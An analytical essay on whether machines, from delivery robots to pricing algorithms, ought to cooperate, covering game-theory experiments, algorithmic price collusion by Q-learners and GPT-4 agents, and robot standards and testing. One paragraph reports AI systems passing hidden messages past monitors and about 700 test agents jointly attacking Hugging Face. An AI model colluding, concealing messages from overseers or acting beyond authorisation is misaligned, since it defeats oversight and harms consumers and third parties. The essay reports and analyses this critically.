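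Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mainly to avoid a risky or unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between broken promises and human cooperation, and their published coefficients imply that cooperation peaks when about 18% of promises are broken. It would be a mistake to design agents to break promises at that rate, because the researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately from persona, and they describe their findings as correlations. The curve may mostly reflect differences between the three kinds of agent. People may have responded to the fair agents' readiness to defend themselves, in which case an agent that openly said "I'll cooperate if you do" might work as well without deceiving anybody.

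Some of the penalty remained, since participants broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people. Overall cooperation was similar partly because fair agents secured more agreements. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the results for Japan and the United States suggest that findings from Chinese students may not apply to everyone.

Still, the study fits what happens between machines, where unconditional cooperators also invite exploitation. A conditional cooperator seems to do better with people too, at least when they bargain as equals over money. A robot and a pedestrian are not equals in this sense on the pavement, and a robot that retaliated against a rude pedestrian by blocking the next one would be intolerable.

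### Cars that always stop

The economic games leave out physical danger, which affects who gives way on a road. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, treats a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as players in a game of Chicken in which a collision is far worse for the pedestrian.

Suppose a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to crossing at once and -10,000 to being hit. She should cross in front of an approaching car only if the chance that it fails to stop is below about one in 10,000. Most drivers would stop for her, but some are drunk or looking at their phones, and she can't tell which. So pedestrians let careful drivers pass partly because some drivers are careless. If she knows a driverless car will always stop, she can cross in front of it whenever she likes.

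Millard-Ball considers several ways this could develop. Pedestrians might take over the streets of city centres, which he thinks could make cities more pleasant to walk in. Authorities might put up fences or punish jaywalking more strictly. Or people might go on driving themselves, because a driverless car would be too slow. If pedestrians stopped such a car 40 times for 15 seconds each time, its passengers would lose ten minutes.

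Some evidence supports the general tendency. Wang and colleagues report that human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to autonomous vehicles than to other drivers. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who worked on the 2021 experiments, warns that autonomous cars will create traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them in. But people probably wouldn't go as far as the model predicts. In the Chicken experiment, 57% of those who expected the AI to give way still gave way themselves, compared with 73% of those who expected a person to give way. Those who gave way would have earned more by pushing ahead, so something other than fear held them back.

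Whether a pedestrian does anything wrong depends on who is waiting. She wrongs nobody by crossing where she has the right of way. But if she strolls in front of a driverless bus and delays its 50 passengers by 15 seconds, they lose more than 12 minutes between them, and it makes no difference to them that the driver is a computer. She has much less reason to wait for an empty delivery van.

A car also can't deter exploitation the way fair agents did, by sometimes refusing to cooperate, because a car that sometimes refused to stop would kill people. Traffic lights and enforceable rules have to protect its passengers instead.

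### Norms that depend on the role

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what counts as cooperative depends on the relationship between two parties, so the right norms for an AI system depend on the role it fills. This helps explain why a negotiating agent may withdraw cooperation from someone who cheats it, while a self-driving car must stop even for a rude pedestrian.

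One account describes four functions that human relationships can serve. *Care* means helping someone in need without expecting anything back. *Transaction* means exchanging benefits and keeping track of them. *Hierarchy* coordinates people with unequal authority, and *mating* concerns sexual partnership. Each kind of relationship has norms that require some of these functions and exclude others. A parent who does not feed a hungry child has failed badly, but a restaurant owner who turns away a hungry person who cannot pay has broken no rule of the relationship between owner and customer. In a sample from the United States, these norms predicted people's moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

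One of their examples is a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply looks like a fault if the chatbot screens people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit if the chatbot teaches mathematics.

The framework also helps interpret the experiments. A Prisoner's Dilemma played for money is a transaction, so conditional cooperation suits the agent's role. A robot looking after a patient has a care role, and should not withhold a glass of water because the patient was ungrateful yesterday. Applying Wang and colleagues' result to care robots would be an ethical mistake, even if patients did become more cooperative.

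The framework is harder to apply to pavements because it focuses on relationships between two parties, such as teacher and pupil, while a pedestrian and a delivery robot are more like strangers. The robot has a transaction with its customer, but none with the people it passes. Earp and colleagues also point out that a company is usually behind an AI system and shapes how it deals with people. A pedestrian who finds a robot in her way is therefore also dealing with the firm that sent it, and she can complain to the firm.

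Earp and colleagues note that their model describes the norms people have but does not show that those norms are good. They base their ethical recommendations on other assumptions, such as the importance of avoiding harm. The distinction matters for robots because people might come to accept that pedestrians should step aside for deliveries. The model could describe that change, but a wheelchair user would have as much reason to object as before.

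### The K-question in mixed groups

Near the end of his commentary, Loke doubts whether the K-question can work in groups of machines and people, because a machine might not be able to answer it well. The machine would have to know what each outcome is worth to the people involved, and a robot cannot see that the man coming towards it has a bad hip or is late for a funeral.

Even if a machine that asks the K-question knew everyone's payoffs, it would still face people who don't ask it. In Karpus and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 70 points each, and two who defect get 30 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets nothing. A machine that asks the K-question cooperates. If 36% of people cooperate with it, as in the American sample, it averages 25 points and the people it meets average 89, whereas it would average 55 if it defected.

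Another difficulty is that people and robots should not always do the same thing. On the pavement, the best arrangement is for robots to give way and for people to walk where they like. The K-question excludes this arrangement if it allows only strategies that everybody follows in the same way, but not if it allows rules that mention roles, because everyone can follow the rule "robots give way to people". This rule might look like the one favoured by the firm that wanted robots with its own logo to go first, but whether something is a person or a robot is relevant in a way that its logo is not, since only the person can be hurt or get tired.

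In groups, a machine may not need to apply the K-question. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2026 model by Hintze and Adami of a game in which players contribute to a common good. Artificial agents that copied the other players' behaviour lowered the threshold for cooperation. This is closer to conditional cooperation than to Kant, and we don't yet know whether it works with real people. Copying also has a limit, since a robot that imitated the people around it might pick up their bad behaviour, such as barging past others.

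A rule based on roles avoids these difficulties, but somebody has to choose the roles. A firm that asks what it would want everyone to do might sincerely answer that pedestrians should keep left and leave the right-hand side to robots. A wheelchair user who has to cross the robots' side to reach her front door would choose differently, but she has no say unless someone asks her the K-question too.

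## When cooperation among machines harms others

Cooperation benefits those who take part, but it can wrong a *third party*, meaning anyone who is affected but does not take part. For example, if delivery firms agreed to give robots the right-hand side of the pavement, their robots could cooperate perfectly and still get in a wheelchair user's way.

In Loke's street examples, cooperation among machines doesn't harm others. His robots form a single file partly to leave space for pedestrians, and a map of cherry blossoms harms nobody. Markets provide clearer cases of harmful cooperation, because people usually want firms to compete.

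### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle online, and each lets a machine set its price. Their daily profits depend on both prices:

| | Price high | Price low |
|---|---|---|
| Price high | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Price low | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the other shop prices high, a machine earns 10 by pricing low and 8 by pricing high. If the other shop prices low, it earns 5 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. This is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the cooperative outcome, in which both shops price high, is a cartel.

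Buyers pay for it. When both machines switch from low prices to high ones, the shops gain 6 between them. Buyers must lose more than that, because their higher payments also have to make up for the profit on kettles the shops no longer sell, and the people who go without a kettle lose too. Suppose buyers lose 9 if both machines price high, and 3 if only one does:

| Prices | Shops' total profit | Buyers' loss | Total for everyone |
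|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One high, one low | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Both high | 16 | 9 | 7 |

In a single round, two selfish machines would both price low, which is best for everyone taken together. Two machines that followed "cooperate first" would both price high, and so would two that applied the K-question, since each gets 8 that way instead of 5. On Curry's theory, two shops that both price high have even solved a problem of cooperation.

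A machine cannot always tell from its owner's payoffs whether cooperation harms others. In the earlier example of two delivery firms, each robot earned 12 minus the total number of robots, because robots slowed each other down. Firms that asked the K-question ran 3 robots each instead of 4, which looked considerate. Now suppose the robots don't slow each other down, but each extra robot makes one more delivery and lowers the price of all deliveries by 1. The firms' payoffs are the same, but cutting their fleets now raises the price from 4 to 6, and their total of 6 robots is what a monopolist would choose. The firms gain 4 between them, while their customers lose 14 because they pay 2 more for each of six deliveries and go without two others.

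Cartels may also be easier to sustain than cooperation in the pavement game. If one shop plays tit for tat, a rival that cuts its price for good earns 10 once and 5 from then on, instead of 8 every round. Keeping the price high therefore pays better if the chance of another round is above 40%, whereas constant cooperation in the pavement game required a chance above two thirds. Two petrol stations on the same road easily exceed both thresholds, since they compete every day and can read each other's signs.

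### Programs that learn not to compete

People who want to fix prices usually have to talk to each other, but pricing programs may not need to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple programs compete in simulated markets. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate of what every price will earn in the long run, given the prices that all the sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. After each round, it updates its estimate for the price it chose:

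new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + discounted value of the best next move)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast the program learns. Suppose α is 0.1 and a program estimates that undercutting is worth 100. It undercuts and earns 10, but its rival responds with low prices, so the discounted value of the program's best next move is only 80. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (10 + 80) = 99. After enough price wars, undercutting no longer looks worthwhile.

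Nobody told the pricing programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Pairs of them still settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below a monopolist's. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the old price. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four.

The punishment is important evidence of collusion, because high prices alone do not prove it. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which programs without memory restricted their output even more than programs with memory. Programs without memory cannot punish a past price cut, so they had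 probably just failed to learn.

The main weakness of the 2020 study is that its programs learned slowly. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would take centuries for a shop that changes its prices once a day. However, the programs started to raise prices much earlier.

Language models avoid most of this delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They did not suggest colluding or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

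The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking of a cartel.

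Some of the agents' plans mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This probably explains only part of the agents' pricing, since just 239 of some 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned price wars. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

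Collusion need not involve prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market between them, each specialising in some of the goods, without communicating directly. Two delivery firms could do the same by each keeping to half of a city. Their robots would rarely get in each other's way, but every restaurant would have only one firm to carry its meals.

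### Petrol stations, hotels and the courts

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Pricing algorithms became common at German petrol stations from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which found that adopting the algorithms raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. They consider this strong evidence of collusion. But a program could also raise margins by predicting demand better, so the case for collusion depends on how the algorithms responded to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which American firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

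US courts have dealt with claims of "collusion by algorithm" since October 2022, when the first such lawsuit targeted RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The law forbids *agreements* between competitors, so plaintiffs have to show that firms using the same software have in effect agreed with each other. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, these cases tend to survive if the plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' confidential data, and to fail otherwise.

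Two appeals courts have disagreed about the same hotel software, made by Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against hotels in Las Vegas, which were free to override the software's recommendations. The guests who brought the claim asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the decision (Brenner 2026, *From The Strip To SCOTUS*). On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against hotels in Atlantic City. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* reports that the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave the software non-public data and that room rates rose while occupancy fell. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that anyone colluded.

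The lawsuits have since spread to petrol. In June 2026 consumers in California sued retailers including Walmart, Marathon and BP, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports that the retailers are accused of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to a firm called Kalibrate.

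These cases matter for Loke's suggestion that a city could run a platform from which robots download "cooperation rules". A platform that only tells robots how to pass each other is harmless, but if competing firms also upload their routes and orders, and it recommends which streets each should serve, it starts to resemble the software in the lawsuits. A general instruction to share data could get the robots' owners into legal trouble.

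The law may also miss the kind of collusion that the experiments produced, because those programs pooled no data and made no agreement. Buyers would still lose just as much. Prosecutors have at least signalled that ignorance is a poor defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### The Cooperative AI programme

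Researchers who want machines to cooperate have themselves warned about these harms. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme to give machines the skills cooperation requires, such as understanding others, communicating and making credible commitments. They note that societies forbid many kinds of cooperation, including students sharing exam answers and firms coordinating prices.

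The skills that let machines cooperate can also serve coercion. A machine that can work out what its partner needs can also work out which threat would hurt most, and one that can make a believable promise can make a believable threat. Engineers cannot simply leave the coercive uses out, because some cooperation depends on them. Contracts, for example, work partly because courts punish people who break them.

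Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, so the term covers more than cartels. Many methods for making AI safe use one system to check or attack another, and these methods may fail if the two systems cooperate. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI acted together in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

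Despite their warnings, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit people overall. They give three reasons. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary and often smaller effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. In both biological and human history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

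In the kettle example, the shops gain 6 and buyers lose 9, so the secondary effect is larger. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. Buyers might refuse to pay the high price if they had agents that could bargain as a group. But their agents could also be a weakness. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

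Dafoe and colleagues also suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion, perhaps including the ability to make commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts. This is a sensible precaution against threats, but it does little against cartels, whose members all consent.

### Counting everyone in "all of us"

The duty to cooperate needs to be revised so that it does not lead machines to form cartels. The revised duty should also handle a hypothetical case in which robots from two firms signal to each other on the pavement and line up so that none of them has to slow down, and pedestrians have to press against the wall to let them through. Each robot saves 20 seconds, and each pedestrian loses 2.

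One option is to have "all of us" include everyone affected when a machine asks what it would want all of us to do. This seems close to the spirit of Loke's proposal, since he wants the data machines share to benefit everybody. But the K-question has no common answer once it includes buyers, because shops want high prices and buyers want low ones. The machine then needs some way to weigh their interests against each other.

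A machine that adds up everyone's gains and losses will price low whatever the other machine does. Pricing low raises the total from 7 to 9 if the other machine prices high, and from 9 to 10 if the other prices low. This is the right result, but by the same rule the machine would keep cutting prices, because further cuts would help buyers more than they hurt the shops, until the price only just covered the cost of another kettle. That would leave nothing for the rent, so no shopkeeper would install such a machine.

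On the pavement, the result depends on how many people are walking. With 30 pedestrians, the robots save 40 seconds and the pedestrians lose 60 in total, so the robots should slow down. With 10 pedestrians, the total loss is only 20 seconds, so the robots may push through. Enough late parcels could even outweigh the delay to a wheelchair user who has to turn back. A designer could give her time more weight, but would then have to decide how much.

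This revision leaves little of the original claim that machines ought to cooperate. A machine's duty would be to do what is best for everyone, and it would cooperate with other machines only when doing so helped. A shop's machine would have the same duty even if there were no other machine to cooperate with.

### Putting duties not to harm first

Another option is to keep the duty to cooperate but rank it below duties not to harm people. A burglar's lookout can't excuse himself by saying he promised to help. Likewise, a machine would have a duty to cooperate only in ways that do not harm outsiders.

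What should count as harm is not obvious. A shop that undercuts its rival reduces the rival's profit from 8 to 2, which is probably a much larger loss than any one buyer suffers from high prices. If a machine may not harm anybody, it may neither keep its price high, which harms buyers, nor lower it, which harms the rival.

We can judge each case by asking what would happen if the machines did not cooperate. Both shops would price low, so their cooperation costs buyers 9. The rival's loss comes from competition, which this limit does not restrict. On the pavement, robots that did not signal to each other would slow down and pedestrians could walk past, so robots must not cooperate to clear a path. But suppose two robots are already stuck bumper to bumper, and a pedestrian has to wait two seconds while one backs up. She is better off than if they had stayed stuck, so the robots are allowed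 to cooperate.

The comparison sometimes rules out acceptable cooperation. Suppose two small delivery firms share a charging dock, which cuts their costs and wins them customers from a third firm. The third firm is worse off because they cooperated, but it had no right to keep those customers. The limit should therefore protect outsiders only from losses they have a claim against. Pedestrians have such a claim because they have a right to walk on the pavement. Buyers have no claim to a particular price, but when they compare prices at shops that appear to compete, they can reasonably expect that the shops are not acting together against them.

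Programs that separately learn to avoid price wars are a harder case, because they have not agreed to anything or deceived anyone. It seems fairer to judge their owners. A shopkeeper who has never heard of algorithmic collusion may not be at fault when the program first raises its prices, but one who knows that the program punishes price cuts and keeps using it for the profit is taking part in the collusion.

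Most of Loke's claim still holds with this correction. Robots should still make way for each other and warn each other of hazards, and designers would still have to build them to do so. But "cooperate first" becomes misleading, since the machine or its designer must first check whether cooperating would wrong somebody. Designers can do much of this checking in advance, because some kinds of cooperation, such as making way on an empty pavement, are nearly always harmless, and others, such as keeping prices in step with a competitor's, seldom are.

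### Requiring only the ability to cooperate

Hammond and colleagues distinguish the capability to cooperate from the disposition to cooperate. This distinction suggests a more modest duty, under which designers would have to make machines able to cooperate, but the machine or its owner would decide when to do so.

The pricing experiments show that leaving cooperation to judgement works badly when whoever does the judging profits from the cartel. Fish and colleagues' agents were not instructed to cooperate, but their ability to do so and their goal of making money were enough to produce high prices. A machine with good moral judgement might refuse, but it would have to be something like Moor's explicit ethical agent, which is far more than a shop needs to set its prices.

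Robots from two firms could use the same radio protocol to make way for each other on the pavement or to clear pedestrians out of their path. Both uses would satisfy the requirement, and so would a robot that carried the protocol but never gave way to anyone. Pedestrians do not gain the robots' skill, so the hope that widely shared skill will protect outsiders does not apply to them.

This leaves a design standard, which requires that machines be able to cooperate. The standard has some value, because robots that cannot signal to each other may fail to cooperate even if all their owners want them to. In a Stag Hunt, the ability to signal might be nearly all they need. But the standard no longer supports Loke's charge that an uncooperative machine behaves unethically, because a machine that can cooperate but doesn't still meets it.

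The standard works better alongside a limit on harm. A car must have a horn, and the driver decides when to sound it, but he has no right to use it to force pedestrians off a crossing. Similarly, a city could require every delivery robot to carry the protocol but forbid firms from using it to push people aside.

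## How a duty to cooperate could be specified and tested

If a city required delivery robots to cooperate without pushing people aside, its inspectors would need a way to tell whether a robot complied. "Cooperate first" doesn't specify anything they could measure. Loke suggests some ways to make it practical but leaves open the basic requirements for each type of robot.

### Loke's proposals

*Cooperative-by-design* follows the model of privacy-by-design, under which engineers build protection for personal data into a product from the start. A robot designed for privacy might blur faces before it stores any footage. A robot designed to cooperate might have rear sensors for backing out of narrow places and a route planner that penalizes routes that delay other robots. Some of these features, such as the rear sensors, are hard to add later because they require new hardware.

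The comparison is weaker for inspection. An inspector can check whether a robot blurs faces by looking at that robot alone, but whether it can get past another robot also depends on the other robot's rules.

Loke's city platform would help with this, because all robots in a city would download the same "cooperation rules" from it. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standards body's overview of robots in public areas, similarly defines a *TripPlan* as an electronic message that gives a robot the schedule, map and rules for a trip. Bern Grush, who led the work, explained in Viodi's *Get Ready for Sidewalk Robots* (2021) that the standard lets a city express its rules and providers understand them. A city could then change the rules by the hour, for example by requiring single file only while children are walking to school.

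Loke also wants robots to pass something like a driving test before they may operate in public. South Korea already has a test of this kind. Since November 2023, a robot that passes has had the same legal status as a pedestrian, and delivery, patrol and transport robots must pass before they may use pavements, according to Edaily. Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* reports that a robot must pass all 16 items in the test. The items it names include speed control, emergency stops, obstacle detection and crossing roads, none of which covers how a robot treats other robots. The Korean scheme shows that certification is feasible, but it mostly certifies safety.

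### One rule, from wording to test

To test cooperation in Loke's example of moving in single file on a narrow walkway, an engineer first needs to know what counts as narrow.

ISO's overview defines the *shy distance* as the minimum distance, set by an authority, that a robot must try to keep from bystanders. Other distances can be expressed as multiples of it. For example, a robot may pass another robot at 0.5 shy distances but might have to stay 3 shy distances behind a person it is following.

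Suppose a city sets the shy distance at 40 centimetres, robots are 60 centimetres wide, and the city wants a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide to be able to pass at any time. Two robots side by side with a 20-centimetre gap between them, plus a wheelchair, need 60 + 20 + 60 + 40 + 70 = 250 centimetres. One robot and a wheelchair need 170. Single file helps where the clear width is between 1.7 and 2.5 metres. Where it is less than 1.7 metres, robots have to wait until nobody is coming.

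The rule might then read:

1. If the clear width within the next 10 metres falls below 2.5 metres, and another robot within 5 metres is going the same way, form a single file before the narrow stretch.
2. The robot in front goes first. If the two are level, the one nearer the kerb goes first.
3. Keep to the kerb side and leave at least 1.1 metres clear.
4. Leave the file once the clear width has been above 2.7 metres for 5 metres.

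The second clause is there because two robots that both try to give way will block the entrance, as apparently happened in Balashikha. The fourth uses a higher figure than the first so that robots do not keep joining and leaving the file where the width fluctuates around 2.5 metres. A robot that measures width to within 10 centimetres has to line up whenever its reading is below 2.6 metres, or measurement error will sometimes cause it to break the rule.

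An inspector could start two robots from different manufacturers side by side on a track that narrows from 3 metres to 2. They pass if one is fully behind the other before the narrow stretch, both leave 1.1 metres clear, and both reach the far end at most ten seconds later than a robot travelling alone would. Without the time limit, two robots that stopped at the entrance and stayed there would pass.

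The inspector should repeat the test with a partner whose radio is dead and with one that doesn't line up, since the weakness of Tennant and colleagues' moral agents appeared only with less cooperative partners. Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work. Ten models of robot make 45 pairs, and a software update to one model means testing it with the other nine again. An inspector could instead test each model against a single reference robot, but two robots that both cooperate with the reference might not cooperate with each other.

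### What the standards for cars specify

Standards for cars are further along. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), known as J3216, covers communication between machines that helps automated vehicles drive. SAE is an engineering association that writes many of the car industry's standards. J3216 has four classes of cooperation, which would look like this if two robots met at a narrow place:

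| Class | What the machines do | At a narrow place |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Report their current state, such as position | Each robot broadcasts where it is |
| B: intent sharing | Report what they plan to do | Each also broadcasts its planned path |
| C: agreement seeking | Work out a joint plan | They settle who goes first |
| D: prescriptive | Follow directions | A city transmitter tells one to wait |

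CCAM Taxonomy's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), from a European project on automated transport, describes the classes as increasingly cooperative. This is doubtful for the last class. A robot that waits when instructed by a transmitter is coordinating with the other robot, but only Class C requires the two to work anything out together.

None of this obliges a car to cooperate. CCAM Taxonomy's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives an example about a pedestrian approaching a crossing, in which a car that receives a status message "may use" it. SAE also states that it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. J3216 defines terms, so a regulator who wanted to require Class C would have to write that requirement separately.

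SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) comes closer to the single-file test. It describes a merge in which roadside equipment directs automated vehicles, and includes a test procedure for simulations and test tracks. SAE considers the procedure suitable for proof of concept, which is a lower standard than a licence to drive. The procedure also tests whether cars follow the roadside equipment's instructions, so it fits Loke's city platform better than his K-question, which each machine answers for itself.

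In January 2017 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed making the lowest class compulsory. All new cars and other light vehicles would have had to broadcast *Basic Safety Messages*, which contain a vehicle's speed, heading, brake status and other details. Radio messages can reach a car from around a corner, outside the view of its cameras. Most organisations that commented supported the proposal, but most individuals raised concerns such as privacy and cybersecurity. NHTSA withdrew it in November 2023, explaining in the Federal Register (2023) that a rival radio technology had emerged and that the communications regulator had given more than half of the radio band to other uses.

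The episode is a Stag Hunt on a national scale. If half of all cars have the radio, both cars have it in only a quarter of their meetings, so early buyers get little for their money. If every car has a radio but the cars are split evenly between two incompatible systems, they still can't communicate in half of their meetings. A regulator could help car makers by picking one system, but an appeal to ethics would not help them decide which to install. Even the mandate would only have made cars report what they were doing, and a car can broadcast its speed accurately without letting anyone merge.

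### ISO 4448

The drafts of ISO 4448, the planned series of standards for robots among pedestrians, went further than those for cars. Wray (2021), in *New standards on the way for delivery robots*, reported that the proposed principles required robots to give way to humans and to "talk" to other machines. Giving way is a form of cooperation, or at least coordination, with people. The second principle requires only that robots be able to communicate with other machines, which is roughly the modest duty to have a capability without having to use it.

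Progress has been slow. In 2021 the group planned four parts, about one a year. Later, Innovation Factory's *Urban Robotics Foundation* gave 2025 as the target for completing the series. Part 1 appeared in August 2024 as a technical report that gives an overview but sets no requirements. Part 2, on operational concepts, was a working draft when ISO closed a round of comments in November 2025. ISO registered a project for Part 3, on how robots anticipate risks during a journey, in May 2026. Part 7, on how robots should behave on human pathways, is the most relevant for Loke, and it reached ISO as a proposal in May 2024. So a city that wants a single-file rule in 2026 will probably have to write its own.

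ISO's *Robotics* describes planned standards that might also help with the platform. They would cover the messages that robots exchange with infrastructure, including lifts, automatic doors and systems for managing shared space. They are intended for system integrators and facility owners, so they may suit hospitals and shopping centres sooner than streets.

### What a pass would prove

Loke accepts that tests cannot anticipate every situation a robot might meet. Even for a single situation, passing a test gives only limited assurance. If a robot completes 300 runs of the single-file test without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. But a fleet of 2,000 robots that each met another at ten narrow places a day would have 20,000 such meetings, and a 1% failure rate would mean 200 blocked pavements. To show with the same confidence that the fleet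 would fail less than once a day, the inspector would need about 60,000 runs without a failure. That many runs are practical only in simulation, where pedestrians' behaviour is based on the programmer's assumptions.

Robots may also behave differently on the street than they did in the test. On the track, their sensors are clean and no customer is waiting. A firm can change its robots' software after they pass. It might even cheat, as Volkswagen did by programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

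Inspectors therefore need evidence from the street as well. Participants in a September 2025 workshop in Boston favoured registering robots and reporting incidents in a standard form, supported by limited "black box" data, according to MassRobotics' summary, *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*. In Traffic Technology Today's *How R2D2 is inspiring sidewalk robot safety*, Grush said that robots should carry identifying marks and signals so that a city's sensors can detect one that is not supposed to be there. The same marks would let a wheelchair user report a robot that blocked her way.

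A robot can also pass the test without any intention to cooperate. The World Economic Forum's *This robot can now observe the rules of the road* (2017) describes a robot that learned to pass people on the right because its trainers penalised it in simulation for passing on the left. It followed a social norm, but its training did not require any concern for why people have that norm.

This doesn't matter for the rule itself, because making way is a duty of right, which a city can enforce whatever the motive. It matters in situations the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a crowd has gathered at a bus stop on a pavement 3 metres wide, where the single-file rule does not apply. A robot that has learned only the rule stays beside its neighbour, while one whose planner counts other people's delay would drop back. An inspector cannot look for good intentions, but could include a few unannounced situations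 like this in the test and check whether the robot makes way.

### Rules that rivals can read

Robots from different firms can follow a rule only if all the firms know it, so a city cannot keep its rules secret from those who would exploit them. Some rules, such as keeping left, are safe to publish, because a firm gains nothing by keeping right once most robots keep left. Other rules can be abused. For example, if the first robot to reach a narrow stretch goes first, a firm can program its robots to speed up whenever they see one ahead. When two robots arrive within five seconds of each other, the city could instead let the one with the lower registration number go first on odd dates and the one with the higher number on even dates, so that speeding up would rarely help.

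Exceptions for urgent cargo are harder to protect from false claims. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) asks what would stop a logistics company from programming robots to exaggerate their priority, and how a traffic authority could check that a robot is carrying medical supplies. If a false claim saves a firm 5 cents and the city checks one claim in 2,000, the fine must exceed $100 to make lying unprofitable. A hospital could also issue a digital pass for each urgent delivery, which would be cheaper than stopping robots to inspect their cargo.

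### Who should write the rules, and whether law is enough

Manufacturers know best what their robots can do, but they could agree on rules that suit all of them and leave pedestrians pressed against the wall. The early work on ISO 4448 had the opposite problem. Wray reported that it involved cities, planners and a Canadian charity for blind people, but that no robot delivery companies had joined yet. A rule written without them might require something that no sensor can do.

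A sensible division would have international bodies set message formats, so that robots don't need different radios in different towns, and have cities set figures such as the shy distance. A representative of Starship suggested a similar division to Wray, with a few universal requirements set nationally and local governments adapting the operation to their area. People who use wheelchairs or white canes should have a say in the figures, because an error of 20 centimetres matters far more to them than to a firm.

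In a city with good rules, law could be nearly enough to get robots to make way for people, which raises the question of what an ethical requirement would add. Traffic law already gets drivers to stop at red lights, whatever their motives. South Korea has extended this approach to robots. According to *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*, certified robots may not jaywalk or cross on red, and their operators must have insurance. ISO likewise insists that any agency belongs to fleet operators and the people who steer robots remotely, not to the robots themselves.

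Liability on its own would do less. It gives firms a reason to avoid injuring people, but nobody sues over a lost minute. If 2,000 robots each held up 30 people a day for a minute, the public would lose 1,000 hours a day. Liability can even discourage cooperation. A robot that pushes a stranded competitor off a tram line might damage it, and the rescuer's owner might have to pay, whereas driving past will usually cost the owner nothing. A city that wanted rescues would have to protect the rescuer's owner from such claims.

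Many cities and regions also still have no detailed regulations for these robots, according to ISO. A firm that uses robots in such a place has no single-file rule to obey, but its engineers still have to decide what the robots will do when the pavement narrows.
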